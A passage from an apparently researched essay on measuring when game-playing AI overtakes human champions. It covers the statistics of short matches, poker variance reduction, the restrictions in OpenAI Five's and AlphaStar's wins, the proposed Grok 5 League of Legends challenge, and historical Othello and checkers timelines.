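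The same calculation gives a clearer answer for the rematch, where the machine's two wins, three draws and one loss favour "equal" over "much weaker" by 63 to 1. Six games can therefore be enough to distinguish between two levels of strength when the gap between them is large.

#### What the calculation leaves out

The model assumes that the chances stay the same from game to game, but players learn. If Kasparov became harder to beat during the 1996 match, Deep Blue faced an unprepared champion in the first game and a prepared one in the last, and an average of the results would not describe its chances against either. The later games may deserve more weight in a forecast, unless the programmers are about to rebuild the machine.

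The model also treats the games as independent. If Kasparov won games 5 and 6 by exploiting the same weakness, game 6 added little evidence beyond game 5. Counting the two as a single loss makes the odds 2.8 to 1 instead of 1.2 to 1. One result can also affect the next through the players' mood, as Keene thought had happened in the 1997 rematch.

A single decision can also change the odds without any change in Deep Blue's strength. If the IBM team had accepted Kasparov's draw offer in game 5 of the 1996 match and still lost game 6, the final odds for "equal" would have been 4.5 to 1.

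### How poker researchers dealt with luck

In poker, the cards are random and players also bluff at random, so a short match reveals even less than in chess. In 2007, Polaris, an early program from the University of Alberta, played professionals in four 500-hand matches of Texas hold 'em with fixed bet sizes. It won one, tied one and lost two. An improved version played six matches in 2008 and won three, lost two and tied one. Neither series was long enough to establish who was better.

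Researchers could play many more hands than chess games, since a hand takes far less time. They could also mirror the deals by having two humans play the program in separate rooms, each holding the cards that the program holds in the other room. Suppose one human wins $5,000 with a pair of aces against the program's kings, while the other loses $10,000 with the kings against the program's aces. The first result alone makes the human look better, but the two together suggest that the program played better, because it won more with the aces than the human did.

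#### Claudico and Libratus

Carnegie Mellon researchers used both methods in April and May 2015, when their program Claudico played four leading specialists in heads-up no-limit Texas hold 'em, a two-player form of poker in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Each specialist played 20,000 hands, 80,000 in all. The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is a compulsory opening bet, here 100 chips, that players use as a unit to compare results.

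That is a large margin by poker standards, but it was significant only at the 90 per cent level, not the usual 95, meaning that two equally strong sides would produce so large a gap more than one time in twenty. The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the result a "statistical tie". In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015), however, Sam Ganzfried, one of Claudico's three builders, called it a relatively decisive win for the humans.

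Ganzfried's description is closer to the evidence. A result that narrowly misses the 95 per cent level does not show that two sides are equal. The score fits an advantage of about 18 big blinds per 100 hands just as well as it fits no advantage. Claudico also made mistakes that had nothing to do with luck. In one hand it folded after betting about half its chips, although it had about a 33 per cent chance of winning and needed only about 25 per cent to justify continuing. It had matched an unusual bet to the nearest size in its prepared strategy, so its figure for the money at stake was wrong.

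Jason Les, one of the four, was struck by how much the program had improved in eight months. That pace suggested it might clearly overtake the professionals in another year, but it took about twenty months. In January 2017 Libratus, a new program from the same laboratory, played 120,000 hands over 20 days against Les and three other professionals. It won $1,766,250 in chips, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*.

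| | Claudico, 2015 | Libratus, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Winner | Humans | Program |
| Margin per 100 hands | 9.2 big blinds | 14.7 big blinds |
| Statistical significance | Above 90%, below 95% | 99.98% |
| Humans who finished behind the program | One of four | Four of four |

The result was clearer mainly because the winning margin was 60 per cent larger. Playing 50 per cent more hands helped less, since it reduces the standard error by only about 18 per cent. If one player is only slightly better than the other, even 120,000 hands might not be enough to show it.

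Both sides learned during the match, so these figures are averages over changing opponents. The professionals met to look for weaknesses in Libratus. Each night a supercomputer identified the weaknesses they had exploited that day and repaired the three most important. In chess, Kasparov had counted on adjusting faster than the machine, but the humans lost that advantage against Libratus.

#### Removing luck from the score

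Variance reduction makes each hand more informative by subtracting an estimate of the luck in it. Suppose that a player's position is worth 100 chips on average before the last card, and that the card actually dealt raises it to 400. The player has gained 300 chips by luck, so the method subtracts 300 from whatever the player ends up winning. A bad card leads to an addition instead. In general,

adjusted result = actual result − sum of (value after each card − average value over all cards that could have come)

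The corrections average out to zero over many hands, so they do not favour either side, even if the estimated values are inaccurate. Better estimates remove more of the luck. Backgammon programs use the same idea to adjust for dice, as GNU Backgammon's *Overall rating* explains.

The most widely used version in poker is *AIVAT* (2016). It corrects for the program's own random choices as well as the cards, and takes into account the other hands the program would have played in the same way. It cuts the standard deviation to about a third. Researchers then need only about a tenth as many hands, because the number needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation.

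*DeepStack* (2017) recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries to play against another program and asked each to play 3,000 hands. With AIVAT, a match of that length could produce a statistically significant result, although 80,000 hands had not been enough in the Claudico match. *PokerSkill* (2026) uses a version of AIVAT that makes 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000 unadjusted ones. Short contests are still a problem without such corrections. In *Poker Arena* (2026), seven language models played 50 tournaments, and four of them finished too close together to rank.

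The correction can even reverse the apparent result. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, lost chips over 10,000 hands against professionals, but the adjusted figures showed that it was superhuman.

This can be abused, because somebody has to supply the estimated values. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) took the Pluribus hands and searched for values that would produce whatever conclusion they wanted. With one set, all 14 players appeared to have won about 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible, since one player's winnings are another's losses. With other sets, they could "prove" that a player had won and that the same player had lost, each time with overwhelming statistical significance. They do not dispute the original finding about Pluribus, but they advise fixing the estimated values before looking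 at the results.

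## Wins in reduced versions of a game: Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Removing luck from a score gives a better estimate of a program's strength at the game it played, but that game is often simpler than the one people care about. Polaris, for example, played poker with fixed bet sizes, so it did not have to make many of the decisions players face in the no-limit game. Researchers start with reduced versions to check that a method works before attempting the full game.

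A program that wins a reduced version of a game may be useless at anything else, but the method that produced it may still produce a program for the whole game, given more training. A contest can also be reduced even when the rules are complete, if the machine receives the game as exact data and gives commands without a mouse or keyboard.

### Dota 2 with one hero on each side

Dota 2 is a video game for two teams of five. Each player controls a "hero", chosen from more than a hundred with different abilities, and collects gold to buy items that strengthen it. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Players see only the parts of the map near their own team's units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that a typical game lasts 45 minutes, during which the program it describes chose about 20,000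 actions. A chess game lasts about 80 moves and a Go game about 150.

The AI company OpenAI began with one-on-one games of Dota 2. On 11 August 2017, its bot beat Dendi, a former world champion, 2–0 on stage at The International, the game's annual championship. Both sides had to play the same hero, Shadow Fiend. Some tournaments include one-on-one games, and OpenAI did not simplify the rules further for its bot. In its announcement, *Dota 2* (2017), OpenAI said its next step was a full team of bots.

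The bot had learned by playing against itself, with a little coaching, and had improved very quickly. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) gives the dates. In early June the bot beat a tester weaker than most players. On 8 July it barely won its first game against a semi-professional rated in about the top 0.01 per cent of players. On 7 August it beat three current or former professionals, though one of them, Pajkatt, won a game. All three thought Sumail, the best one-against-one player, would work out how to beat it. Arteezy, a top professional who lost to it 10–0 on 9 August, also thought Sumail could.

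Sumail lost 6–0 on 10 August to a version of the bot that had trained for an extra day, and he called it unbeatable. He won two games out of three against the earlier version, which had beaten Arteezy. Arteezy had judged that earlier version correctly, but a stronger one had already replaced it. Kasparov had made a similar mistake about Deep Blue, although IBM had needed fifteen months to exceed his expectations.

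#### How players beat the bot

Pajkatt won his game by buying a healing item unusually early and luring the bot into a fight it predicted it would win. The bot had never trained against this tactic, so OpenAI added the item to its training.

OpenAI then let visitors to The International try to beat the bot by any means they liked. In more than 1,000 games they found three ways:

- Some lured the computer-controlled soldiers that accompany each side into chasing them around the map, until the bot's undefended tower fell.
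- Others bought two items that made them faster than the bot at the start, killed it early and used the lead to kill it again.
- A few very skilled players landed several attacks in quick succession before either hero had grown stronger.

The first two required only behaviour the bot had not encountered in training, not a better player than Dendi. OpenAI thought it could fix these faults individually in the one-on-one game, but recognised that this would not work in the team game, where unfamiliar situations come up constantly.

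#### What a specialist expected

In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan tried to work out what the win meant before OpenAI had released many details. He guessed correctly that the bot could play only Shadow Fiend against Shadow Fiend. He compared it to a bot for the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee, which beat professionals as long as both sides used one particular character in one particular arena.

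Irpan suspected that OpenAI had needed few breakthroughs. One-against-one play depends mainly on precise control of a single character, which he could imagine a program learning by trial and error. He expected large-scale strategy to be hard, and wrote that existing approaches could not solve Dota 2 or StarCraft and that "we need new ideas."

Irpan was right about the bot but too pessimistic about the method. He had guessed that the 2017 bot used Proximal Policy Optimization, an existing learning algorithm, and the later team program used that algorithm on a far larger scale. OpenAI had also overestimated what the next step would require. It had collected 5.8 million expert games because it thought it might start by imitating people, but the team program learned without any human games.

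### The team version in 2018

*OpenAI Flaws and Deceptions* (2018), by an esports commentator, gave OpenAI's bots an "almost 100%" chance of crushing the best teams at The International 2018 and predicted a 3–0 win over the tournament's champions. But the commentator thought such a win would mean little. OpenAI had announced that both sides would use the same five heroes, all simple to play, and the commentator argued that this reduced the game to calculation. The bots would also have played that line-up a million times, while the humans might be trying it for the first time.

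By early August, OpenAI had widened the choice to 18 heroes. Its new program, OpenAI Five, consisted of five copies of one neural network, each controlling a hero. It played a public test in San Francisco against five players, most of them former professionals working as commentators. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* (2018) reports that their ratings still put them in the top 0.05 per cent of players.

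Before the match, Fogged, one of the human players, jokingly gave his team a 20 per cent chance, and an OpenAI engineer said it could go either way. The machine won the first game in 21 minutes and the second in 24. It coordinated attacks well and seemed to start them as soon as it was strong enough. But it dealt poorly with invisible opponents, and one of its heroes stood still when a player blocked its path.

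After choosing heroes for the second game, the program estimated its chance of winning at 76 per cent. For the third game, the online audience deliberately chose a terrible line-up for it. The program put its chance at 2.9 per cent, and lost. Who selects the heroes, and from what list, can therefore matter as much as how well either side plays afterwards.

Fogged now gave his team a 5 per cent chance of winning if the machine chose its own heroes. He said of the coming championship, "The bots will win." His teammate MoonMeander expected professionals to lose a few games at first and then bring their chances close to even.

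#### Two losses 17 days later

OpenAI Five lost both of its games at The International in Vancouver. The Brazilian team paiN Gaming beat it in 51 minutes, and a team of Chinese stars beat it the next day in 45. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each game.

Three conditions had changed since San Francisco. The opponents were much better. One team, paiN, was among the top 18 in the world, and the Chinese players had won an average of about $1 million each in tournaments. A third party had chosen the line-ups. OpenAI had also removed a restriction that many players thought had made the earlier games unlike real Dota.

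That restriction concerned couriers, the units that carry items to heroes. In San Francisco each hero had its own courier that opponents could not kill, whereas a normal team shares one that can die. The extra couriers brought the machine's heroes a constant supply of healing items, so they could keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. OpenAI Five had trained with a single courier for only six days before the championship.

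OpenAI did not think this change caused the losses, and blamed too little training, bugs and parts of the program that still followed fixed scripts. Two games are too few to tell whether these problems or the strength of the opponents caused the losses. Berner and colleagues add that the team had gambled on hurried changes to the training settings in the last few days before the games, which may also have contributed. They write that they already felt the program was probably weaker than the very best humans. If they did, their view was more accurate than Fogged's or the commentator's.

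The commentator based the forecast on a format that OpenAI had abandoned by the time of the championship. The forecast was also about the champions, the European team OG. The machine did not play OG in Vancouver, but it did the following April.

### The win over the champions

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG 2–0 in a best-of-three match under the normal courier rule, so its method had not depended on the extra couriers. The win took about eight more months of training.

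By then the program had been learning for ten months and had played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota 2, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025). That review still cites the match as evidence of superhuman play, but places it at The International 2018, where the machine lost. Whenever the game or the program changed, OpenAI had avoided restarting the training by using a technique it called surgery, which transfers what a network has learned to a modified network. It did this more than twenty times, including once for a new version of the game eight days before the match.

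Several restrictions remained:

- Both teams chose from 17 heroes out of 117, one fewer than in San Francisco.
- Players could not use items that let one person control several units at once.
- Fixed scripts decided which items the machine's heroes bought and controlled its courier.
- The program received about 16,000 values describing everything its team could see, all at once, while humans had to move their view around the map and click on things.

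#### How much of the game 17 heroes cover

Two teams of five different heroes can be drawn from a pool of 17 in about 4.9 million ways, and from a pool of 117 in about 22 quadrillion. The match therefore allowed about one in five billion of the possible line-ups.

That figure overstates how much the machine had left to learn, because much of the game is the same whichever heroes are in it. When Berner and colleagues trained with 80 heroes instead of 17, early training ran about 20 per cent slower. They suggested that a program could reach a similar level with about 20 per cent more training time.

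The experiment gives only limited support for this. It covered early training, and the researchers acknowledged that the slowdown might get worse later. They also tested every version in games with the same five heroes. So the result shows that practising with 80 heroes hardly harmed the program's play with those five, but not how well it played the other 75.

#### The public games

A 2–0 score is weak evidence of who was stronger, since a team exactly equal to OG would win the first two games one time in four. One such match also "does not prove a broad understanding" of what humans might try, according to Berner and colleagues. They opened the program to the public from 18 to 21 April to see whether unusual play could beat it consistently.

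OpenAI Five played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4 per cent. OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, because people often gave up when they were losing. Without those games, it still won 99.0 per cent.

Twenty-nine teams, fewer than one in a hundred of those that played, beat the program, winning 42 games in total. It was much harder to exploit than most people would have expected after the 2017 event, though the public games used the same small set of heroes.

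OpenAI also found that the method could still improve. After the match, it trained a second program from scratch on the final version of the game. After two months, with about a fifth as much computing as the original, the new program won over 98 per cent of its games against the final OpenAI Five.

The machine's win over OG came 20 months after its win over Dendi. An observer in 2017 who expected self-play to carry over to five-player teams was right. Whether it also carries over to the whole game has not been properly tested, because OG never faced the machine with the other 100 heroes in play.

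### StarCraft II

StarCraft II is usually played between two people. Each gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the other's. The game runs in real time, and each player must send out scouts to see what the other is doing. The three "races", Protoss, Terran and Zerg, have different units and buildings, and most professionals specialise in one.

DeepMind's program AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games. DeepMind then had many versions of it play each other in a league, training new versions to beat the old ones. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) announced that the program had won two matches in December 2018, both 5–0, first against Dario Wünsch (TLO) and then against Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). DeepMind had kept both results secret until January.

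AlphaStar could play only Protoss against Protoss, one of six possible pairings, and only on one map, although it played by the normal rules and the company described these as games without restrictions. TLO, a top Zerg player, had to play Protoss, so five of the ten wins came against a player not using his main race. MaNa was a better test because he was among the ten strongest Protoss players.

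Each human also faced a different version of AlphaStar in every game. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, counts eleven versions in eleven games, including one game played later. TLO and MaNa therefore had much less chance than Lee Sedol and Kasparov to learn about an opponent in one game and use what they learned in the next.

#### Speed and precision

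Most of the argument after the announcement was about how AlphaStar controlled its army. DeepMind reported an average of about 280 actions per minute for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and said the program took about a third of a second to react. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking.

Averages are misleading here because many human actions achieve nothing. TLO's figure was high partly because he used keys that repeat a command rapidly. Korzekwa, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies AI progress, examined MaNa's second game. He found that MaNa's fastest five seconds, at 615 actions per minute, came early, when he was switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar's fastest five seconds, at 495, came in battle, where almost every action counted.

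Korzekwa then looked at 15 other games between professionals. The players' rates usually peaked at 200 to 350 during battles, and he could not confirm that anyone had exceeded 450 with useful combat commands alone. In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, its rate in battle reached almost 500 or more. It also directed each unit with perfect accuracy, which a person using a mouse cannot do.

He concluded that AlphaStar's speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match, and that it had probably won through speed. His figures are approximate because he had to judge for himself which actions belonged to a battle, but they still undercut DeepMind's argument, which relied on averages. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note conceding that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

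#### MaNa's win

In the ten December games, AlphaStar received data on everything visible to its side, anywhere on the map. Humans see about one screen at a time and must move a camera to look elsewhere. DeepMind trained a version with a similar limit, and MaNa played it live on 24 January 2019. He won by exploiting an obvious flaw in how it managed its units.

Korzekwa considered three explanations: the camera made the game harder for the program, the new version had trained too little, or AlphaStar had always had such weaknesses and MaNa had found one. He favoured the first two. The new version seemed less able to handle events on opposite sides of the map. It had also trained for seven days, half as long as the versions that beat MaNa. Earlier versions with about seven days of training had lost 94 per cent of their games against the ones that beat him.

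DeepMind's own measurements complicate this explanation. DeepMind reported that a version using the camera had become almost as strong as one that saw everything, with an internal rating above 7,000, about the level of the programs that had beaten MaNa 5–0. If the version MaNa played in January was close to that rating, neither the camera nor the short training explains much, and a lasting weakness becomes more likely. The ratings came from games against other versions of AlphaStar, which may never have played the way MaNa did.

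One game is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but it gave reason to doubt that the 10–0 score meant humans had no chance.

Early in 2019, Korzekwa asked friends, colleagues and some members of an online group when a program that used only the image on the screen and played at human speed would clearly surpass the best humans. The median of the 20 usable answers was two years. He thought he had worded the forecasting questions too loosely to conclude much from the answers.

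#### Playing strangers online

From July 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the public European servers against people who had agreed that they might face it. It now had to use the camera, and DeepMind had consulted professionals about limits on its speed. In games that players believed were against AlphaStar, Korzekwa saw its rate peak at 380, outside combat. It also no longer played only Protoss. A Dutch player who beat a suspected AlphaStar account saw it lift its buildings off the ground, which Protoss cannot do.

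AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest league. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* reports that it finished in the top 0.15 per cent of about 90,000 players, or roughly the top 135. It won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players, which corresponds to an Elo rating about 130 points above its average opponent's.

That is a remarkable result under much fairer conditions, but it is far from 10–0 against professionals. Korzekwa estimated in September that this version would not be favoured to win a rematch with TLO. He also noticed it making mistakes that skilled humans almost never make, such as trapping its own units with its buildings and sticking to a failing plan.

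Experts disagreed about how much AlphaStar had achieved. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, called it essentially superhuman and had not expected this for another couple of years. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, thought it was the strongest StarCraft program so far but "not yet even close to playing at a world champion level". He also thought it was still vulnerable to unfamiliar strategies. DeepMind considered its StarCraft challenge complete.

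Churchill's view fits the evidence better, because AlphaStar had not beaten the world's best player. A program can outrank 99.8 per cent of players and still lose to the few professionals it must beat to be called dominant.

### Which restrictions mattered

| Restriction in the early wins | What happened once it was lifted |
|---|---|
| Dota 2: one player a side, one hero | A new program lost to professionals in 2018 and beat the champions in 2019 |
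| Dota 2: a safe courier for every hero | Two losses after six days of training without it, then the win over OG |
| Dota 2: 17 heroes, no control of extra units | Not tested against the champions |
| StarCraft II: Protoss only | AlphaStar still reached Grandmaster |
| StarCraft II: whole-map view and very fast, exact control | AlphaStar lost to MaNa, then reached Grandmaster but did not beat the best player |

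Lifting the restrictions on what the machine had to learn mostly took its builders time, since a program that learns from its own games can practise with a new rule for as many simulated years as somebody will pay for. Limits on sight and speed, by contrast, remove an advantage that human opponents cannot train to match. AlphaStar's results suffered most after DeepMind imposed those limits, but DeepMind also made other changes, so the comparison does not isolate the limits' effect.

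OpenAI never put its program through a similar change. Berner and colleagues did not think that the program's direct access to data gave it a significant advantage. It reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the 250 typical of humans. Irpan had argued in 2017 that extra speed would help less in Dota 2 than in StarCraft, because a player controls one hero rather than an army. But he expected exact movement and exact knowledge of everyone's health to favour the machine. MoonMeander described a moment in San Francisco when he was about to kill a hero and a courier delivered a healing item. The bot used it on the hero instantly, which he was sure no human could have done. Fogged killed the hero soon afterwards.

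It is not always clear whether a restriction helps the machine or the humans, and OpenAI's ban on illusions, which are copies of a hero, could have helped either. The players in San Francisco first assumed that OpenAI had banned illusions because they would confuse the machine. They later learned of a concern that the machine might control many copies perfectly, which would have been too hard on the humans. Berner and colleagues gave a third reason, that letting the program control several units would have been technically complicated.

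### The Grok 5 challenge

In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed testing whether Grok 5, the planned next model from his company xAI, could beat the best human team in 2026 at League of Legends, a game similar to Dota 2 that also has teams of five. The contest would impose human-like limits from the start. According to IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker*, the machine would watch a monitor through a camera, with no better than normal human eyesight, and would not react or click faster than a professional.

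Musk named T1, the South Korean team that had just won another world championship. T1 replied, "We are ready. Are you?" Its star, Lee "Faker" Sang-hyeok, said in December that he believed his team would win.

These terms address the main objections to AlphaStar's December wins. They would also make the task much harder by requiring the system to interpret a picture, which OpenAI Five and AlphaStar did not have to do. Berner and colleagues decided against training on screen images because it would have multiplied the computing they needed.

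In April 2026 the match still had no date. That month Faker discussed it on South Korean television with Lee Sedol, who had lost to AlphaGo ten years earlier. NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話* reports that Faker doubted Grok 5 was ready for such a complex game. Both men thought its reactions had to be limited. Faker said the match would be meaningless if a machine could dodge every attack instantly. He also said he was prepared to accept defeat, according to OhmyNews' *인간과 인공지능의 두 번째 대결이 임박했다*, a Korean opinion piece whose title describes the contest as imminent.

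By early December 2026, no match or date for one had been reported, and Grok 5 had not been released. On 10 November, Musk said it should surpass a leading rival model within "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026). That would be January or February 2027, after the year he had set for the challenge.

T1 is no longer the reigning champion either. Mein-MMO's *T1 scheitert bei den Worlds 2026, sorgt sogar bei Kommentatoren für Freudentränen* (2026) reports that the team lost its world championship semi-final 3–1 to the Chinese team Bilibili Gaming on 9 November. Musk may need a different opponent if he still wants to play the best team in the world.

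## How long the gap between first win and dominance has been

A forecaster who cannot tell how far a method will improve can instead look at how long machines took to go from first win to dominance in other games. The forecaster chooses a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases, and uses its typical delay as the estimate. This requires dates for both events in each game, and several of those dates are disputable.

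### The dates

In the table, a question mark means the date is doubtful. An asterisk means the opponent was a leading player but may not have been the reigning champion.

| Game | First win | First match win | Dominance | First win to match win | First win to dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon | July 1979, BKG v Villa | The same short match | 1995–2002? | None | 16–23 years? |
| Othello | June 1980, The Moor v Inoue | August 1997, Logistello v Murakami | By August 1997 | 17 years | At most 17 years |
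| Checkers | August 1992, Chinook v Tinsley | April 1994, Chinook v Oldbury | By 1996 | 20 months | About 4 years |
| Chess | February 1996, Deep Blue v Kasparov | May 1997, Deep Blue v Kasparov | About 2006? | 15 months | About 10 years? |
| Go | March 2016, AlphaGo v Lee* | The same match | May 2017 | 3 days | 14 months |
| Shogi | April 2017, Ponanza v Sato | May 2017, Ponanza v Sato | By May 2017? | 7 weeks | At most 7 weeks? |
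| StarCraft II | December 2018, AlphaStar v MaNa* | The same match | Not yet | None | Unfinished |
| Dota 2, 17 heroes | April 2019, OpenAI Five v OG | The same match | Untested in the full game | None | Unfinished |
| Stratego | 2025, Ataraxos v Niemeijer* | The same match | August 2025 | At most 3 weeks | Weeks |
| Drone racing | January 2026, TII Racing v Kim | Not yet | Not yet | Unfinished | Unfinished |
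| Table tennis | Not yet | Not yet | Not yet | Not started | Not started |

The gap between first win and dominance has shrunk from more than a decade to a few weeks, partly because champions in the later games faced machines at a later stage of development. The clearest case is shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in which programs began beating active professionals in 2013. Amahiko Sato, who held the prestigious Meijin title, did not lose to a program until 2017, when he was beaten by Ponanza, which was probably already the stronger player.

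*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) concludes that machines had almost certainly overtaken the best human Go player by the end of 2017. In May that year, AlphaGo won a three-game match against Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world. Three games are weak evidence, but in October DeepMind reported that a new version had won 89 of 100 games against the one that played Ke. If the May version had even an 11 per cent chance of beating Ke in each game, the new one should have been at least his equal.

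#### Four recent cases

In Stratego, a board wargame, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and identifies the opponent's pieces mainly by attacking them. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe a 20-game series between their program Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. In August 2025, people attending the world championship played Ataraxos 40 times and won twice.

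The gap looks longer if counted from an earlier program, DeepNash. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that DeepNash won 84 per cent of its games on an online platform and ranked among the top three players there. Humans stayed ahead for another three years, although DeepNash came from an industrial effort that had cost millions of dollars. Training Ataraxos, which used different techniques, cost a few thousand dollars.

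The online strategy game Generals.io has no row in the table because its strongest players are leaders of a public ranking rather than champions. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that trained for seven days on four graphics chips and beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The second score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, but the human still won more than a third of those games.

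An autonomous drone from the University of Zurich beat championship pilots at drone racing in 2023, but according to heise online's *Autonomous drone beats human drone world champion in race*, the researchers had chosen the course and the hardware. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in Abu Dhabi, where the organisers chose the course and the hardware. Human pilots steer by video from a camera on the drone, and TU Delft considers its drone's single forward-looking camera closer to what they use.

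Nine months later, Minchan Kim, the human world champion, beat a drone from TII Racing in a best-of-nine final. DroneDJ reports that each had won four races when the drone clipped a gate in the last one. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, written for the institute behind the losing drone, says that few people in the arena had expected this outcome. The drone's first wins over a reigning champion therefore came in a contest it lost, as Deep Blue's first win had. A different team had built the Delft drone, so Kim's victory doesn't show that machines had become worse.

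Table tennis is at an earlier stage. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that its robot Ace could not beat professionals in April 2025 but won a game against one that December. Between February and April 2026, it won matches against seven of eight professionals. None was a reigning world champion, and they had little chance to study Ace beforehand. Miu Hirano, once fifth in the women's world ranking, lost to Ace and guessed that it could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men.

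### Othello from 1980 to 1997

Othello players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

In June 1980 an Othello program called The Moor beat Hiroshi Inoue, the reigning world champion. One of its programmers was David Levy, who later made the two forecasts about chess. *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* (Rosenbloom, 1981) describes a tournament for eight invited players: Inoue, the American champion Jonathan Cerf and six programs. Rosenbloom's own program, Iago, played each of the other seven once. If Inoue did the same, he played six games against programs, which would explain why the usual account is that The Moor won one game of a six-game match.

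One game against each of six programs is weaker evidence of The Moor's strength than six games against The Moor would be, because even six fairly weak programs had a good chance of winning one game between them.

The programs then improved quickly. In January 1981 Iago won all eight of its games at a Santa Cruz tournament for programs. Halfway through their game, Iago had two discs to The Moor's 32, but it won 51–13 because a player who holds many discs early tends to run out of good moves. Rosenbloom had started with almost no knowledge of Othello and had worked on Iago for about five months.

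Cerf, by then the world champion, reviewed the tournament and judged the top programs "equal (if not superior) to the best human players". If Cerf was right, machines had caught up within seven months of their first win. But the evidence was weak, since no human had played in Santa Cruz. As late as 1994, a human player, Colin Springer, scored four points out of five in an open tournament, as many as Logistello, which later became the strongest program (University of Alberta, *Tournament Results*).

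Nobody could settle the question because human tournaments did not admit programs and nobody arranged a match. In 1993 Hans Berliner, who had written the backgammon program BKG, claimed in a computer magazine that human Othello players were refusing all challenges because they sensed they would lose. The claim angered Takeshi Murakami, a leading Japanese player. Murakami recalls in *Othello* (2000) that he wrote to Berliner offering to play anyone, "living or otherwise". No match took place because Berliner's wife was ill and they found no sponsor.

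Michael Buro, who wrote Logistello, approached Murakami in 1995. Murakami won the world championship in November 1996, and Buro invited him to Princeton for a six-game match the following August. Some Japanese players urged him to refuse because they feared a defeat would make Othello look simple. Althoefer (1997) wrote that nobody had played such a match in Othello before.

Murakami lost all six games, the closest 27–37 and the worst 9–55. He had hoped to win one game but, after studying Logistello's earlier games, thought his chances were very slim.

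He later explained why. He could follow several lines of play 10 to 15 moves ahead, while Logistello examined every line to 14 moves and promising ones to 22. With 24 squares still empty, it could work out the winner and the final score in about six minutes. Human experts often make mistakes with only five squares left, because they have to picture the result of a move that can change the colour of up to 18 discs.

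*Frequently asked questions about the match* says that Logistello ran on an ordinary PC and examined about 160,000 positions a second, less than a thousandth of Deep Blue's speed. Buro had published its methods and hundreds of its games, so Murakami could prepare far better than Kasparov had for Deep Blue.

The score alone does not prove dominance, because a player with a 39 per cent chance of winning each game would still lose six in a row one time in twenty. The margins and Murakami's judgement are stronger evidence. He wrote that he would have lost even if he had been ten times stronger.

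Othello has the longest wait for a match win in the table, at 17 years, but mostly because it took that long for somebody to organise and pay for a match. The prize money was $4,000, compared with $1.1 million for Deep Blue's rematch with Kasparov. Programs may have become the stronger players at any time after 1980.

### Checkers from 1992 to 2007

Marion Tinsley lost only five games of checkers between 1950 and 1992. In December 1990 he won one of 14 exhibition games against the program Chinook and drew the rest, his closest match result in more than 40 years.

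Chinook won two games, lost four and drew 33 in the title match of August 1992. The losses were also useful to its builders, since three came from mistakes in the opening and the fourth was a forfeit in a drawn position. An observer who looked only at the wins might have expected Chinook to dominate within months.

Schaeffer's team worked on these faults for the next two years. They got a much larger collection of opening moves from another programmer, had Chinook check every position in it, and looked for surprising moves that Tinsley might not know. They also fixed errors in the program's endgame tables. A new computer with twice as many processors, each five times as fast, let Chinook search at least two half-moves deeper.

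In April 1994 the new version of Chinook played a practice match against Derek Oldbury, who had become the official human champion when Tinsley resigned the title. Chinook won three games and drew nine. Both sides agreed to keep the score secret until after the rematch with Tinsley. The result was technically a machine's first match win over a reigning checkers champion, although everyone regarded Tinsley as the better player.

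The rematch began in Boston in August 1994. Tinsley drew the first six games, though he struggled to save the second. He then withdrew because he felt unwell, and doctors diagnosed cancer a few days later. Chinook received the title. The University of Alberta's *Project Milestones* attributes this win to "human frailty".

The organisers flew in Don Lafferty, whom Schaeffer's team considered the second-best human player, as a replacement. He and Chinook won one game each and drew 18. Chinook won a second match in January 1995 with one win and 31 draws. Tinsley had hoped to play for the title again that summer, but he died in April.

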